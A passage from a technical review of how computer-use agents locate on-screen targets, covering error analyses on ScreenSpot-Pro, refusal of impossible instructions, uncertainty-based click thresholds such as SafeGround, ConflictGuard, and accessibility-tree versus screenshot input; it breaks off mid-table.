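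Mismatched coordinates caused a further problem, because the commercial models give positions on the shrunken image. In an early run on ScreenSpot-Pro, GPT-5 answered (662, 541) for a target spanning 1,774 to 2,113 pixels across and 1,586 to 1,618 down. Jahin and Parvez traced this to an image reduced from 3,840 to 1,024 pixels wide. Multiplying the answer by that factor, 3.75, gives (2483, 2029), which still misses. A factor of about 2.95 would put the click inside the target, so a correction that seems reasonable can still leave a good answer counted as a miss.

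They dealt with this by shrinking every image to at most 1,500 pixels themselves and converting the answers back to the original scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 hit 36.3% of the software-drawn targets and none of the real ones, even though 23% of its clicks on real screenshots counted as close. Tiny targets could explain a very low score, but a score of exactly zero suggests that a conversion error may remain.

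### Whether the two tests conflict

In the GUI-Perturbed tests by Wang and colleagues, three localisers scored 27 to 56 points lower on relational instructions than on direct ones. The scores also give an estimate of how many misses on relational instructions come from the wording:

share due to wording = (direct accuracy − relational accuracy) / (100% − relational accuracy)

The result is 76% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 79% for GTA1-7B and 86% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Some of this may reflect unclear phrases, but poor aim at named targets accounts for at least about three quarters of the misses.

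This contradicts GUI-Primitives less than it seems to. If a model is told to "click the button above Email" and clicks Email, Wang and colleagues count a loss caused by relational wording, while Jahin and Parvez count a click outside both candidates, so the same mistake supports opposite conclusions. The instructions in GUI-Primitives also never name the target, so its results can't show how many targets a model would have hit with a direct instruction.

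The pages also differ. Wang and colleagues used ordinary websites, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B hits 86.9% of named targets, while the real screenshots in GUI-Primitives come from the desktop test UI-Vision. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports that the same model hits only 1.2% of UI-Vision targets with basic descriptions and 0.5% with spatial ones. When accuracy is already this low, relational wording can hardly reduce it further. In a different set-up, which the paper calls agent mode, the model's overall UI-Vision score rises from 0.9% to 16.5%, so the test procedure causes some of those misses.

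Stronger localisers lose accuracy on UI-Vision when descriptions use spatial wording. In the same paper, the 3-billion-parameter GroundNext scored 72.9% on basic descriptions and 50.6% on spatial ones. It had trained on similar desktop software, so unfamiliar screens are unlikely to explain the gap.

The tests differ more clearly on which direction models handle best. Wang and colleagues' models did better with "right of" than with "left of" or "above". In GUI-Primitives, 15 of the 19 models did better with "left of". When they landed on a candidate, the models chose correctly 97% of the time for "left of" and 72% for "right of". The preference probably depends on page layout, since it changes between tests.

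### Repairing misses one stage at a time

Another way to find the cause of a miss is to improve the description and see whether the localiser then hits the target. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-Ground Tech Report*, did this with 1,534 ScreenSpot-Pro items. Their 4-billion-parameter localiser, Phi-Ground, missed 951 of them with the original instructions. Each later stage used only the items it still missed.

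| Change that led to a hit | Items | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a fuller description from the screenshot | 292 | 30.7% |
| o4-mini wrote a description with the target marked, and people corrected it | 236 | 24.8% |
| The team repeated the previous step up to seven times | 88 | 9.3% |
| None, with text near the target in a language the localiser had not learned | 117 | 12.3% |
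| None, for other reasons | 218 | 22.9% |

Better descriptions fixed 55.5% of the misses in the first two stages, so misreading seems to be the main problem. In one example, the instruction mentioned a keyword, and the localiser clicked the word "keyword" instead of the white input box. It found the box when the planner's description mentioned the white rectangle. In another, o4-mini predicted that a button would be in its usual place in the upper right corner, but it was in the centre because two pages were open.

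The 55.5% is probably too high. Each stage gave the localiser another attempt, and some attempts would have succeeded by luck. The team didn't rerun the original instructions to measure this. They also tested only the misses at each stage, so the count leaves out any hits that a new description would have turned into misses. Counting only the first stage's repairs gives an accuracy of 57%, but the localiser scored 51.5% when it used o4-mini's descriptions on the whole test. The new wording therefore seems to have turned about 85 earlier hits into misses.

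Phi-Ground also depends on descriptions more than most models do, because it was trained on long ones that cover function, position and appearance. With o4-mini's descriptions, the 7-billion-parameter version gained 11.8 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 6.2 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 2.2 for OS-Atlas-7B and 1.4 for UGround-v1-7B.

Aim also affects Phi-Ground's accuracy. In a separate training experiment, the team shrank screenshots at random so that the model trained on smaller targets, and its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose from 24.8% to 32.8%. The 218 unexplained misses also include some on very wide screens, where the coordinates drifted off the target. Others involved places that are hard to describe, such as a blank cell in the 13th row and 8th column of a table.

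### Precision errors and ambiguity errors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *BAMI*, studied 50 ScreenSpot-Pro misses by TianXi-Action-7B. They hid random parts of each screenshot, ran the localiser 300 times and mapped where the answers fell. They found:

- 27 ambiguity errors (54%), in which similar elements or misleading words distracted the model
- 10 precision errors (20%), in which the model found the target but its answers were consistently off
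- 7 knowledge gaps (14%), in which the model didn't recognise what the instruction meant
- 6 other errors (12%)

An "ambiguity error" here describes the model's behaviour, and the instruction itself may be clear. With only 50 cases, the true share of ambiguity errors could be from about 40% to 67%, and the share of precision errors from about 11% to 33%. Even so, this sample contains more wrong choices than cases of poor aim.

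The Phi-Ground team suggests that both kinds of error come partly from writing coordinates as digits. Suppose the correct position is 789. An answer of 189 has one wrong digit and misses by 600 pixels, while 801 has three wrong digits and misses by 12. Ordinary training penalises wrong digits instead of distance, so it may favour the worse answer. If so, a model could choose the right element and still click far from it, and a researcher would mistake this for a misread description. But the team tried one training penalty that was smaller for nearby digits and another that weighted the hundreds, tens and units differently. Neither helped once the training set was large, which makes the digit explanation less convincing.

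BAMI's correction method tackles precision and ambiguity separately and needs no further training of the localiser:

1. The localiser predicts a box. The software hides that area and asks again, until it has two or three different candidates.
2. A second model chooses among the candidates. Its prompt tells it to consider what each element does, to follow common interface patterns and to prefer controls to plain labels.
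3. The software crops the screenshot around the chosen box, keeping 50% to 70% of it, and repeats the procedure inside the crop.
4. The click goes to the centre of the final box.

With GPT-5 as the second model, TianXi-Action-7B improved on ScreenSpot-Pro as follows:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Localiser alone | 51.9% |
| With cropping | 55.2% |
| With a choice among candidates | 54.3% |
| With both | 57.8% |

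The two gains, 3.3 and 2.4 points, add up to almost the full 5.9, as expected if the two steps fix different misses. Cropping helped more, although precision errors were the smaller group. If the 50 cases are typical, precision errors lowered the localiser's accuracy by about 10 points and ambiguity errors by about 26. Cropping therefore recovered roughly a third of the points lost to precision errors, while choosing among candidates recovered less than a tenth of those lost to ambiguity errors. The second step can work only when the right element is among the two or three candidates, and even then the chooser can pick the wrong one.

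BAMI raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 40.8% to 51.9% and OS-Atlas-7B from 18.9% to 41.6%. Cropping probably accounts for nearly all of the OS-Atlas gain, since Li and colleagues' ReGround had already reached 40.2% with a single crop. BAMI doesn't depend on GPT-5, as it brought TianXi-Action-7B to 56.2% with a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, which can run locally.

BAMI also tested giving the localiser fuller descriptions. This didn't significantly improve accuracy and sometimes added errors, the opposite of the Phi-Ground result. The most likely reason is that the localisers were trained differently. A fix that works on one localiser therefore doesn't show why localisers miss in general.

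### Error labels that depend on the definition

Other error counts are hard to use because each paper defines poor aim in its own way. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* reports that half of GroundNext's errors on its training data were near misses. It counts a click as a near miss if its distance from the target is less than a tenth of the largest possible distance from that target on the screen. For a target in the middle of a 1,920 × 1,080 display, that allows an error of about 110 pixels, so the click could land several buttons away.

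*GUI-G²* (2025) reports 63 errors on icons and 19 on text in ScreenSpot-v2 and concludes that understanding is the main limit. But icons are often smaller than text labels, so they are harder to hit as well as to interpret.

### An experiment that would decide

To separate bad aim from misread descriptions, an experiment would vary the wording of the instructions and the size of the targets independently. It would use several hundred real screenshots and give each target a direct instruction, one that locates it relative to a landmark, and one that reverses that relation and so points to a different element. The localiser would see every screenshot at normal size and as an enlarged crop that still contains the landmark.

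The localiser would also have to state which element it means before it clicks. Choi and colleagues use a similar rule in their study of agent failures, counting a grounding error only when the model's reasoning identifies the correct visible target and the action then misses it or fails to activate it. Written reasoning doesn't always match what a model does, so researchers should also record which element lies under each click. Running every instruction several times would show how many misses disappear by chance. People should take the same test, with no boxes to choose from.

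Hints would provide another test. *FineState-Bench* (2026) tests the same agent with and without a box around the area where it should act, and it can also give a written description, alone or with the box. A model predicts those boxes, so they can be wrong, but an experiment with annotated targets could use the true ones. If a clear description fixed most misses, the localiser had misread the original instruction. If only the box helped, the localiser had understood the instruction but couldn't find the element. Misses that remained even with the box would point to poor aim.

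Jahin and Parvez propose, but haven't run, three tests that could show what went wrong when a localiser misreads a description. The tests change the screenshot by covering the text with grey blocks, replacing it with random letters, or swapping icons for similar-looking ones with different meanings.

The share of misses caused by bad aim rather than misread descriptions probably differs between localisers and between screens. Small localisers already miss rarely on ordinary web pages when the instructions are direct, so wording should account for most of their other misses there. Aim should account for a larger share on two-monitor desktops with tiny targets. The experiment should also include a current model such as GPT-6 Astra, which none of these studies tested.

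## Whether a localiser can tell when not to click

Every item in the previous section's tests had a right answer on the screen. In use, a planner can describe a button that isn't there, or one that the localiser can't find, and the best response is then not to click. A localiser can decline to give a location, or it can attach a measure of doubt to its answer and leave the decision to the agent's software. The evidence for both approaches is mixed.

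### Why localisers answer anyway

Most training examples pair a description with a target that is on the screen, so the model is rarely shown what to write when nothing fits. The hit-or-miss reward doesn't teach it to refuse either, because every point scores 0 when there is no target. Refusal has to earn a reward of its own to score better than a click.

The output format adds to the problem. Once a model starts writing a coordinate, it must produce a digit next, and it picks the most likely one even when all are unlikely. If the close button is missing, the most likely digits give the position where close buttons usually appear. *T2T Technical Report* describes this pattern, with localisers placing an absent close button near the top right corner.

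T2T therefore has its localiser check whether the target is present and lets it decline if not. A second model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviews the declined cases with a prompt telling it to assume the target is probably missing. This strictness suits T2T because it collects training data, where a wrong refusal only discards an example. In an agent, a wrong refusal would block a step the user asked for.

### Refusals on VenusBench-GD

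Zhou and colleagues made the 900 refusal items in VenusBench-GD by taking descriptions that matched an element and changing the stated type, text, position or appearance until nothing on the screen fitted. For example, a description of an icon in the upper left corner might be changed to say upper right. Models are told to answer (−1, −1) if the task is infeasible, and only refusals in that format count. The table compares refusal scores with the average score on the three basic tasks, which describe a visible target by name, position or appearance.

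| Model | Basic tasks | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.0% | 63.8% |
| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | 83.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6.6% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4% | 18.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 59.1% | 0.2% |
| GTA1-32B | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| Holo1.5-72B | 85.2% | 0.0% |

Holo1.5-72B was the best at finding visible targets and never refused. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 163 of the 900 items, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which is built on it, refused only two. The extra training on interfaces seems to have removed most of the base model's limited ability to tell when not to click.

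A high refusal score doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. GPT-4o found few visible targets and still refused 43% of the impossible items. The prompt also seems to permit refusal only in the refusal task, so the other scores may not measure how often a model with that permission would reject a valid description.

Newer localisers show that training can restore the ability to refuse. *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal scores of 76.3% for its 2-billion-parameter model, 61.6% for the 8-billion version and 73.1% for the 30-billion version, while the older UI-Venus-1.0-7B scored 0%. The smallest model scored highest on refusal but lowest on the basic tasks, so it may just refuse more readily. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the next generation's 27-billion-parameter model a score of 80.1% on the whole of VenusBench-GD,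 which includes refusal.

### Refusals and false rejections on OSWorld-G

OSWorld-G has 564 items, 54 of which are impossible instructions, so a localiser that never refuses can score at most 90.4%. GPT-6 Astra's 86.70% corresponds to 75 wrong answers, and up to 54 of those could be failures to refuse rather than misplaced clicks. Some researchers drop the impossible items. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026), for example, reports tests on only the 510 possible instructions.

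*MEGA-GUI* measured both kinds of mistake. Before searching for the target, its system can use Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the screen offers a way to carry out the instruction. The table compares refusals under different prompts for this check with refusals when the same model had to decide whether to refuse and locate the target in one step.

| Check | Impossible instructions refused | Possible instructions rejected |
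|---|---|---|
| None (one-step localising) | 38.9% | Not reported |
| Yes or no | 68.5% | 6.3% |
| Reasoning first | 72.2% | 9.9% |
| Reasoning first, image enlarged 2× | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning first, image enlarged 3× | 74.1% | 6.9% |
| Reasoning first, with rules that favour acting | 68.5% | 3.3% |

The last prompt tells the model to answer yes if it sees even slight evidence that the instruction is possible. With this prompt, the model rejected about 17 valid instructions, compared with about 27 for the prompt with the highest refusal rate. MEGA-GUI uses this prompt because wrongly rejecting a valid command frustrates users. The gap between 78.0% and 68.5% is about five of the 54 items, so it could easily be due to chance.

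MEGA-GUI switched the check off for ScreenSpot-Pro, where every instruction has a target, so its score of 73.18% does not reflect the valid clicks that the check would have blocked.

### A run of 1,000 steps

Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 steps, that 2% of its descriptions fit nothing, and that its localiser always hits a target that is present. Without a check, the agent makes 20 wrong clicks and 980 correct ones. If the MEGA-GUI rates carried over, the checks would have these effects:

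| Check | Wrong clicks prevented | Correct clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 14 | 62 |
| Reasoning first | 14 | 97 |
| Reasoning first, image enlarged 2× | 16 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, with rules that favour acting | 14 | 32 |

Every version loses more correct clicks than it saves wrong ones, because the agent has 49 possible steps for each impossible one. A check saves more clicks than it loses only when

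s × r > (1 − s) × f

where s is the share of descriptions that fit nothing, r the share of those that the check refuses, and f the share of valid descriptions that it rejects. For the version with rules that favour acting, s must be above about 4.6%. In OSWorld-G it is 9.6%, so the check catches 37 impossible items and loses 17 possible ones. The same check can therefore raise a benchmark score and lower the number of correct clicks in use.

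The check is slightly more useful when the localiser is less accurate. If the localiser would have missed 10% of the valid targets, about 3 of the 32 false rejections also prevent wrong clicks, so the check prevents 17 wrong clicks and loses 29 correct ones.

Some errors also do more harm than others. A false rejection may waste a few seconds if the planner rewords the request, while a click on the wrong Delete button may destroy a file. With a perfect localiser and 2% impossible steps, the most lenient check is worthwhile if a wrong click does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a false rejection. A developer could run the check only before payments, deletions and other steps that are hard to undo.

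### SafeGround

The alternative to a yes-or-no check is to estimate how uncertain the localiser is about each point. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, do this by asking the same localiser repeatedly, without access to its internal workings:

1. The localiser answers the same request ten times, with random variation switched on. The software picks one of the ten points at random as the proposed click.
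2. The software divides the screen into squares of 14 pixels and counts the points in each one. It drops squares with 30% or less of the highest count, and joins the remaining neighbours into regions.
3. It scores each region by the average share of points in its squares, and converts these scores into fractions p(1), p(2) and so on that add up to 1.
4. It combines three measures of spread. The first, with a weight of 0.6, is 1 minus the sum of the squared fractions. The second, with a weight of 0.2, is the entropy of the fractions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The third, also weighted 0.2, rises as the second-best region catches up with the best.
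5. If the total is at or below a threshold, the agent clicks. Otherwise it abstains or passes the request to a stronger model.

If all ten points fall in one square, the total is about 0.02. If seven fall in one square and three in another some distance away, the three measures are 0.42, 0.88 and 0.43, and the total is about 0.51. If the points split evenly between the two squares, as they might when two Delete buttons are equally plausible, the total is 0.70.

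The threshold comes from held-out items with known answers. For each possible threshold, the software counts the clicks it would accept, n, and the wrong ones among them, X. It then works out how high the true error rate could plausibly be:

upper bound = the largest rate R for which P(X or fewer errors in n clicks, if the error rate is R) ≥ 0.05

The software keeps the largest threshold whose upper bound stays within the error rate that the developer will tolerate, called α. The guarantee is then

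P(error rate among accepted clicks ≤ α) ≥ 95%

For example, if a threshold accepts 100 held-out clicks and 25 are wrong, the observed error rate is 25%, but the upper bound is about 33%. The threshold would therefore pass for α = 34% but fail for α = 30%. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% would need about 300 accepted clicks with no errors.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes that future clicks and the held-out ones are exchangeable, as if all had been drawn at random from the same pool. It also applies to the average error rate over all accepted clicks, so a localiser could be wrong on 10% of the text buttons and 60% of the icons and still satisfy it.

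Another weakness is that the proof applies only to a threshold fixed in advance, whereas the procedure tries every threshold and keeps the largest that passes. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the true confidence may be somewhat below 95%. Still, when Wang, Fan and Wang split ScreenSpot-Pro at random 100 times, the average error rate stayed below the chosen limit for every localiser.

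The lowest error limit in the results for passing doubtful cases to a stronger model is 34%, which allows about a third of accepted clicks to be wrong. Stricter limits can be impossible to meet because some wrong clicks have as little spread as correct ones. The procedure detects this before anyone deploys the agent, which is useful, but a 34% limit is far too loose for the checkout pages that the paper uses to motivate the method.

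In the next table, Gemini 3 Pro answers whenever the local model's spread exceeds a threshold. The scores cover the 80% of ScreenSpot-Pro that the team didn't use to set that threshold. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 53.28%.

| Localiser | Alone | With Gemini, 34% limit | With Gemini, 38% limit | With Gemini, 46% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.41% | 58.66% | 57.87% | 53.20% |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.69% | 55.18% | 54.86% | 51.38% |
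| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.58% | 53.68% | 54.70% | 50.43% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.45% | 53.44% | 52.73% | 49.25% |
| GTA1-7B | 46.88% | Unattainable | Unattainable | 53.12% |

Combining Gemini with Holo1.5-7B beat Gemini alone by 5.38 points, so the two models must miss partly different targets. With Holo1.5-3B the gain over Gemini was only 0.16 points, and the main benefit was fewer calls to the expensive model. For GTA1-7B, the spread barely separated correct clicks from wrong ones. Its AUROC, the chance that a random wrong click is rated more uncertain than a random correct one, was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. The other five localisers scored between 0.75 and 0.82.

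Passing a case to a stronger model is wasted effort if that model also fails. *LEASH* (2026), which hands whole OSWorld tasks from a weak agent to a strong one, acknowledges that its score estimates how likely the weak agent is to fail, not how much the strong one would help.

### Clicks that are consistent and wrong

The spread of a localiser's answers can reveal an error only if those answers vary. Wang, Fan and Wang note that their method is less informative for localisers that almost always give the same answer. *MEGA-GUI* describes this behaviour in crowded design software, where Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning the same wrong coordinates with high confidence until the search ran out of attempts.

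Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady measured how often a localiser is wrong when two of its answers agree. Their system runs Indeed-UI-32B, a specialised localiser, on the full ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot and again on an enlarged crop around its first answer. If the two points differ by at most 1% of the screen's width and height, the system accepts the second point. This happened for 1,191 items, and 117 of the accepted clicks (9.8%) were wrong. Among the 390 items where the points differed more, 40.3% of the second answers were wrong.

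Agreement is therefore informative, but 117 of the localiser's 274 errors passed the check. In 43 of those cases the target was entirely outside the crop, so the second look could not correct the mistake. In 72 others the target was inside the crop, but the localiser still chose the wrong place.

Comparing the localiser's second answer with the full-screen answer of a different, 8-billion-parameter model worked better than checking the localiser's agreement with itself, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.72. This requires an extra call, and the second model isn't always right when the two disagree. When the system used the second model on all the items it would otherwise have accepted, the number of correct answers fell by six overall. Using it only after a disagreement, with one further look if the conflict remained, raised accuracy from 82.67% to 85.33%.

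Drawing more samples from one model helps less. In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers per item from each of several models. Always picking the best of the eight would have raised accuracy by only 5.1 to 11.0 points. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 50.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro in these tests, so all eight answers would have been wrong for at least 38% of the items. If those answers cluster, their low spread is falsely reassuring. When there was a correct answer, it often appeared only once or twice, and choosing the most central point brought almost no gain.

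A localiser's confidence can also mislead. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, averaged the probability that MAI-UI-8B gave to each token of its answers. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the average was 0.94, but the model's accuracy was 49.4%. They also asked EvoCUA-8B whether two of its clicks in the statistics program Stata were correct. It gave each a 0.98 probability of being correct, but one was wrong.

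Their alternative looks at each digit of the coordinate and weights doubt about it by place value:

uncertainty = (100 × H(hundreds) + 10 × H(tens) + H(units)) / 111

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for that digit, which is high when several digits have similar probabilities. In the Stata example, the correct click had low entropy in the hundreds digit and high entropy in the units digit, where a mistake moves the point by only a few pixels. The wrong click had high entropy in the hundreds digit and low entropy in the units digit. An unweighted average ranked the correct click as more uncertain (1.41 against 0.92), while the weighted score ranked the wrong click as more uncertain (1.90 against 0.35).

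The weighted score needs only one answer from the model, compared with ten for SafeGround. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the weighted score reached an AUROC of 0.79 for MAI-UI-8B and 0.86 for EvoCUA-8B, while SafeGround's combined score reached 0.68 and 0.70. The weighted score requires access to the model's probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide, and it can't detect a wrong answer when the model gives every digit a high probability.

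### When the page is not like the test

A guarantee calibrated on still screenshots can fail on changing pages even if the localiser performs exactly as before. Calibration counts a click as correct if it falls inside the target in the screenshot, even if the target has moved by the time the agent clicks. SafeGround's ten samples are all drawn from that same screenshot, so they can agree perfectly even when the button has moved.

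If m is the share of otherwise correct accepted clicks that go stale, then

error rate on the live page ≤ α + (1 − α) × m

Su and colleagues found that 1.2% of targeted actions went to a changed area on a quiet desktop, and 15.9% did on self-changing pages when no software voided outdated clicks. Counting all of these as misses, which overstates the harm, would raise a 34% limit on misses to about 35% and 45% respectively. Drawing ten samples one after another can also make the screenshot older. The software would need to check separately for screen changes just before the click.

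The assumption that future clicks resemble the held-out ones can also fail when conditions change. MAI-UI-8B's average confidence was 0.95 on ScreenSpot-v2 and almost the same on ScreenSpot-Pro, but its accuracy was 94.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 49.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro. A confidence threshold set on the easier test would probably accept most clicks on the harder one, and about half of them would be wrong. SafeGround's calibration items all had a target, so they don't cover cases where the target is missing. A localiser that always puts a missing close button in the same corner would show little spread, even though the button isn't there.

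*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 ways of scoring uncertainty on four open models and four tests. The methods ranked similarly across these settings, with an average correlation of 0.71. Between open models and commercial ones, where only eight methods were usable, the correlation fell to 0.08. A developer who switches to a commercial model therefore has to choose the method again as well as reset the threshold. The team also drew circles around clicks, sized to contain the target's centre at a chosen rate. These circles can miss the centre more often than intended when conditions in use differ from those in calibration.

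### Stopping when instruction and screen conflict

The agent as a whole can also decide not to act. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ConflictGUI, which pairs ordinary phone instructions with altered versions that contradict either themselves or the screen. For example, an agent might be told to click the delete button to save a file, or asked for the red button when every button is blue. The agent succeeds on the altered versions only if it ends the task and reports failure.

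The ten models completed about 74% of the feasible steps on average, but most stopped for fewer than one in ten conflicts. Some identified the conflict in their written reasoning but clicked anyway. Refusing when asked for a point evidently doesn't carry over to stopping as an agent. UI-Venus-1.5-8B refused 61.6% of the impossible VenusBench-GD items, but it stopped for only 0.9% of the self-contradictory instructions and 2.0% of those that contradicted the screen.

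A prompt to check the instruction first helped some models. GPT-5 went from stopping on 4.4% and 1.1% of the two kinds of conflict to 50.6% and 48.4%, with no loss on feasible steps. UI-Venus-1.5-8B barely improved. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which changes the model's internal activations while it runs and needs no retraining. They call the combination ConflictGuard:

1. The team feeds matched feasible and conflicting instructions to the model and records its activations, the numbers that each layer computes. For each kind of conflict, they find the direction in which the activations differ.
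2. They find another direction that separates stopping from clicking.
3. When the agent is running, the software measures how closely its activations match the conflict directions. If either match passes a threshold, it pushes the activations towards stopping. Otherwise it changes nothing.

| Model | Feasible steps | Self-contradictory instructions | Conflicts with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% → 76.4% | 9.4% → 84.2% | 7.4% → 71.4% |
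| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.2% → 70.8% | 9.6% → 69.0% | 13.2% → 71.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6% → 76.8% | 5.2% → 46.0% | 5.0% → 42.8% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% → 71.4% | 0.9% → 44.2% | 2.0% → 66.6% |

The threshold in the third step matters because UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success on feasible steps fell from 76.8% to 29.2% when the team pushed the model towards stopping on every step.

Whether the method improves overall accuracy depends on the model. If 20 steps in 1,000 contain a conflict, Qwen3-VL-32B would handle about 14 more of them correctly and fail about 10 more feasible steps. Qwen3-VL-8B would handle about 12 more conflicts correctly but fail about 34 more feasible steps, so the method would improve its overall accuracy only if conflicts made up more than about 5.5% of steps.

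With the same settings, the method also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal score on VenusBench-GD from 19.2% to 73.2%. Zhou and colleagues had measured 63.8% for a model of the same name without any intervention. The two teams probably gave the model different prompts and different ways to refuse, so refusal scores from different papers are hard to compare.

Conflicts are harder to handle when they emerge partway through a task. In 50 longer tasks of this kind, Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% without help, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard. On 50 feasible tasks, the paper's averages suggest that ConflictGuard led to one fewer success.

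A missing target may just be further down the page, so ending the task is often the wrong response. An agent needs to distinguish a target that is not on the current screen from a task that is not possible, but ConflictGUI rewards only stopping. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) trains a phone agent on two alternatives to ending the task. The agent asks a question when the instruction has several readings, and continues once the user answers. When the next step is a payment or a deletion, it stops at that screen and hands control back to the user.

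## Screen pixels or page structure, and how much localisation decides

A localiser has to find its target in an image, but most software also keeps a machine-readable description of its interface. A web browser holds a tree of the elements on a page, called the DOM, and an operating system maintains an accessibility tree for screen readers. An agent that reads this page structure can select an element by name without locating it in an image. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 40 open-source agent programs in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* and found that 58% used only screenshots, 15% used only page structure, and 27% used both.

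### What page structure adds

A screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a button or whether that button is enabled. In *TACTILE*, Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) built a tool that gives agents this information on Mac computers. For each element, the accessibility tree can list a role such as button, a name, a current value, an exact position, the actions the element supports, and whether it is enabled, selected or focused.

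If a button supports a press action, the software can trigger it directly, so the button's size and position on the screen don't matter. The press should work even after a banner pushes the button down the page, as long as the program still lists the same element.

Tactile uses structure first and falls back on the screenshot:

1. It reads the accessibility tree and, if asked, also runs text recognition on the screen.
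2. It converts all positions to one coordinate system and merges entries that seem to describe the same element, such as a line of text that overlaps a button.
3. It gives the agent a ranked list of candidates, each labelled with the source it came from.
4. The agent picks a candidate. Tactile uses the element's own press action if there is one, and otherwise clicks the centre of the recognised text. If neither source helps, the agent has to click by sight.
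5. Tactile reads the interface again to check that the expected change happened.

In a test with the video-call program Zoom, the list first held 52 candidates, and a later reading with the date picker open contained 468 elements. Each reading took 0.24 to 0.85 seconds. Tactile has to shorten such lists and may drop an element that the agent needs later.

The table shows how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did on Mac desktop tasks with and without Tactile.

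| Tasks | Codex alone | Codex with Tactile |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with useful structure | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Applications with little or unreliable structure | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% |

These percentages imply about 150 tasks, so the overall gain is about 13 tasks and the gain in the second row is two. Some of the overall gain could be chance. Tactile also adds text recognition and a check after each action, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from structure. A second comparison covered four agents on 96 tasks and found gains of 2 to 11 points. However, a task counted as solved with Tactile if any of three runs succeeded, including the run without Tactile, so extra attempts alone would raise that score.

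A larger gap appears on websites. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave the same models either a text version of the page structure or only screenshots. They ran 519 tasks, with a limit of 40 actions per task, on a normal website and again on a version with an added obstacle, such as a slow response or a false "Saved" message.

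| Model | Structure, normal site | Screenshots, normal site | Structure, with obstacle | Screenshots, with obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 28.1% | 44.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 10.2% | 35.1% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 33.7% | 31.6% | 15.8% |

The two versions ran in different agent software, which probably explains part of the gap. The agents also failed in different ways. With screenshots, 57% of the failures were action failures, such as repeating an action without progress. This fits agents that keep missing a button, although the category also includes plans that failed. With page structure, 75% of the failures came from the agent declaring the task finished when a required change was missing. Structure can help an agent press the right button, but the agent still has to check that the press worked.

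### Where page structure is missing or wrong

Some programs expose only part of what they display. Liu and colleagues found that the messaging program WeChat exposes some standard controls, but its chat timelines often need text recognition or a visual click. The video editor CapCut exposes its menus and dialogs but not its timeline or trim handles. Remote desktops and drawing canvases have the same problem. Other elements have a role but no name, or list an action that doesn't work reliably when called.

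Screenshots, in contrast, work with any program that a person can see. The strongest models no longer need structure for most ordinary desktop tasks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces official results on a revised version of OSWorld. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the revised benchmark's tasks without an accessibility tree.

Structure can also differ from what the screen shows. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a human review of Android screens in which 10.6% of the listed elements had no valid visual counterpart, and 37.4% of the screens had at least one such element. A page can also update between the software reading its structure and taking the screenshot.

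### Setting structure against the screen

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models follow the screenshot or the page structure when the two disagree. In one item, a highlighted control on a website reads "Reservations". The team changed this text to "Budget Truck" in the page structure but not in the screenshot. The model then chose what the control said from a fixed set of answers. It also answered from the screenshot alone, which shows whether it could read the control.

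The test has 735 items. Thirty are ordinary visible controls for comparison, and the rest belong to five families of conflict.

| Family | Items | How structure and screen disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 120 | The team replaced a text value in the structure with another from the same page |
| Mobile widgets | 50 | The structure lists an icon, image or switch as a text label |
| Desktop graphics | 60 | The structure lists an icon as text, or text as an icon |
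| Stale mobile elements | 250 | The structure lists an element that may not be on the screen |
| Live websites | 225 | The team found the disagreement on a real page and edited nothing |

The main measure covers only the items that the model could read:

gap = items read correctly from the screenshot but answered from the structure when both were present / items read correctly from the screenshot

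The table gives results for the edited web text. Its last column covers outdated values on live websites, where a clock, price ticker or counter changed after the software read the page structure but before the screenshot.

| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Followed edited structure | Gap | Followed outdated structure on live sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
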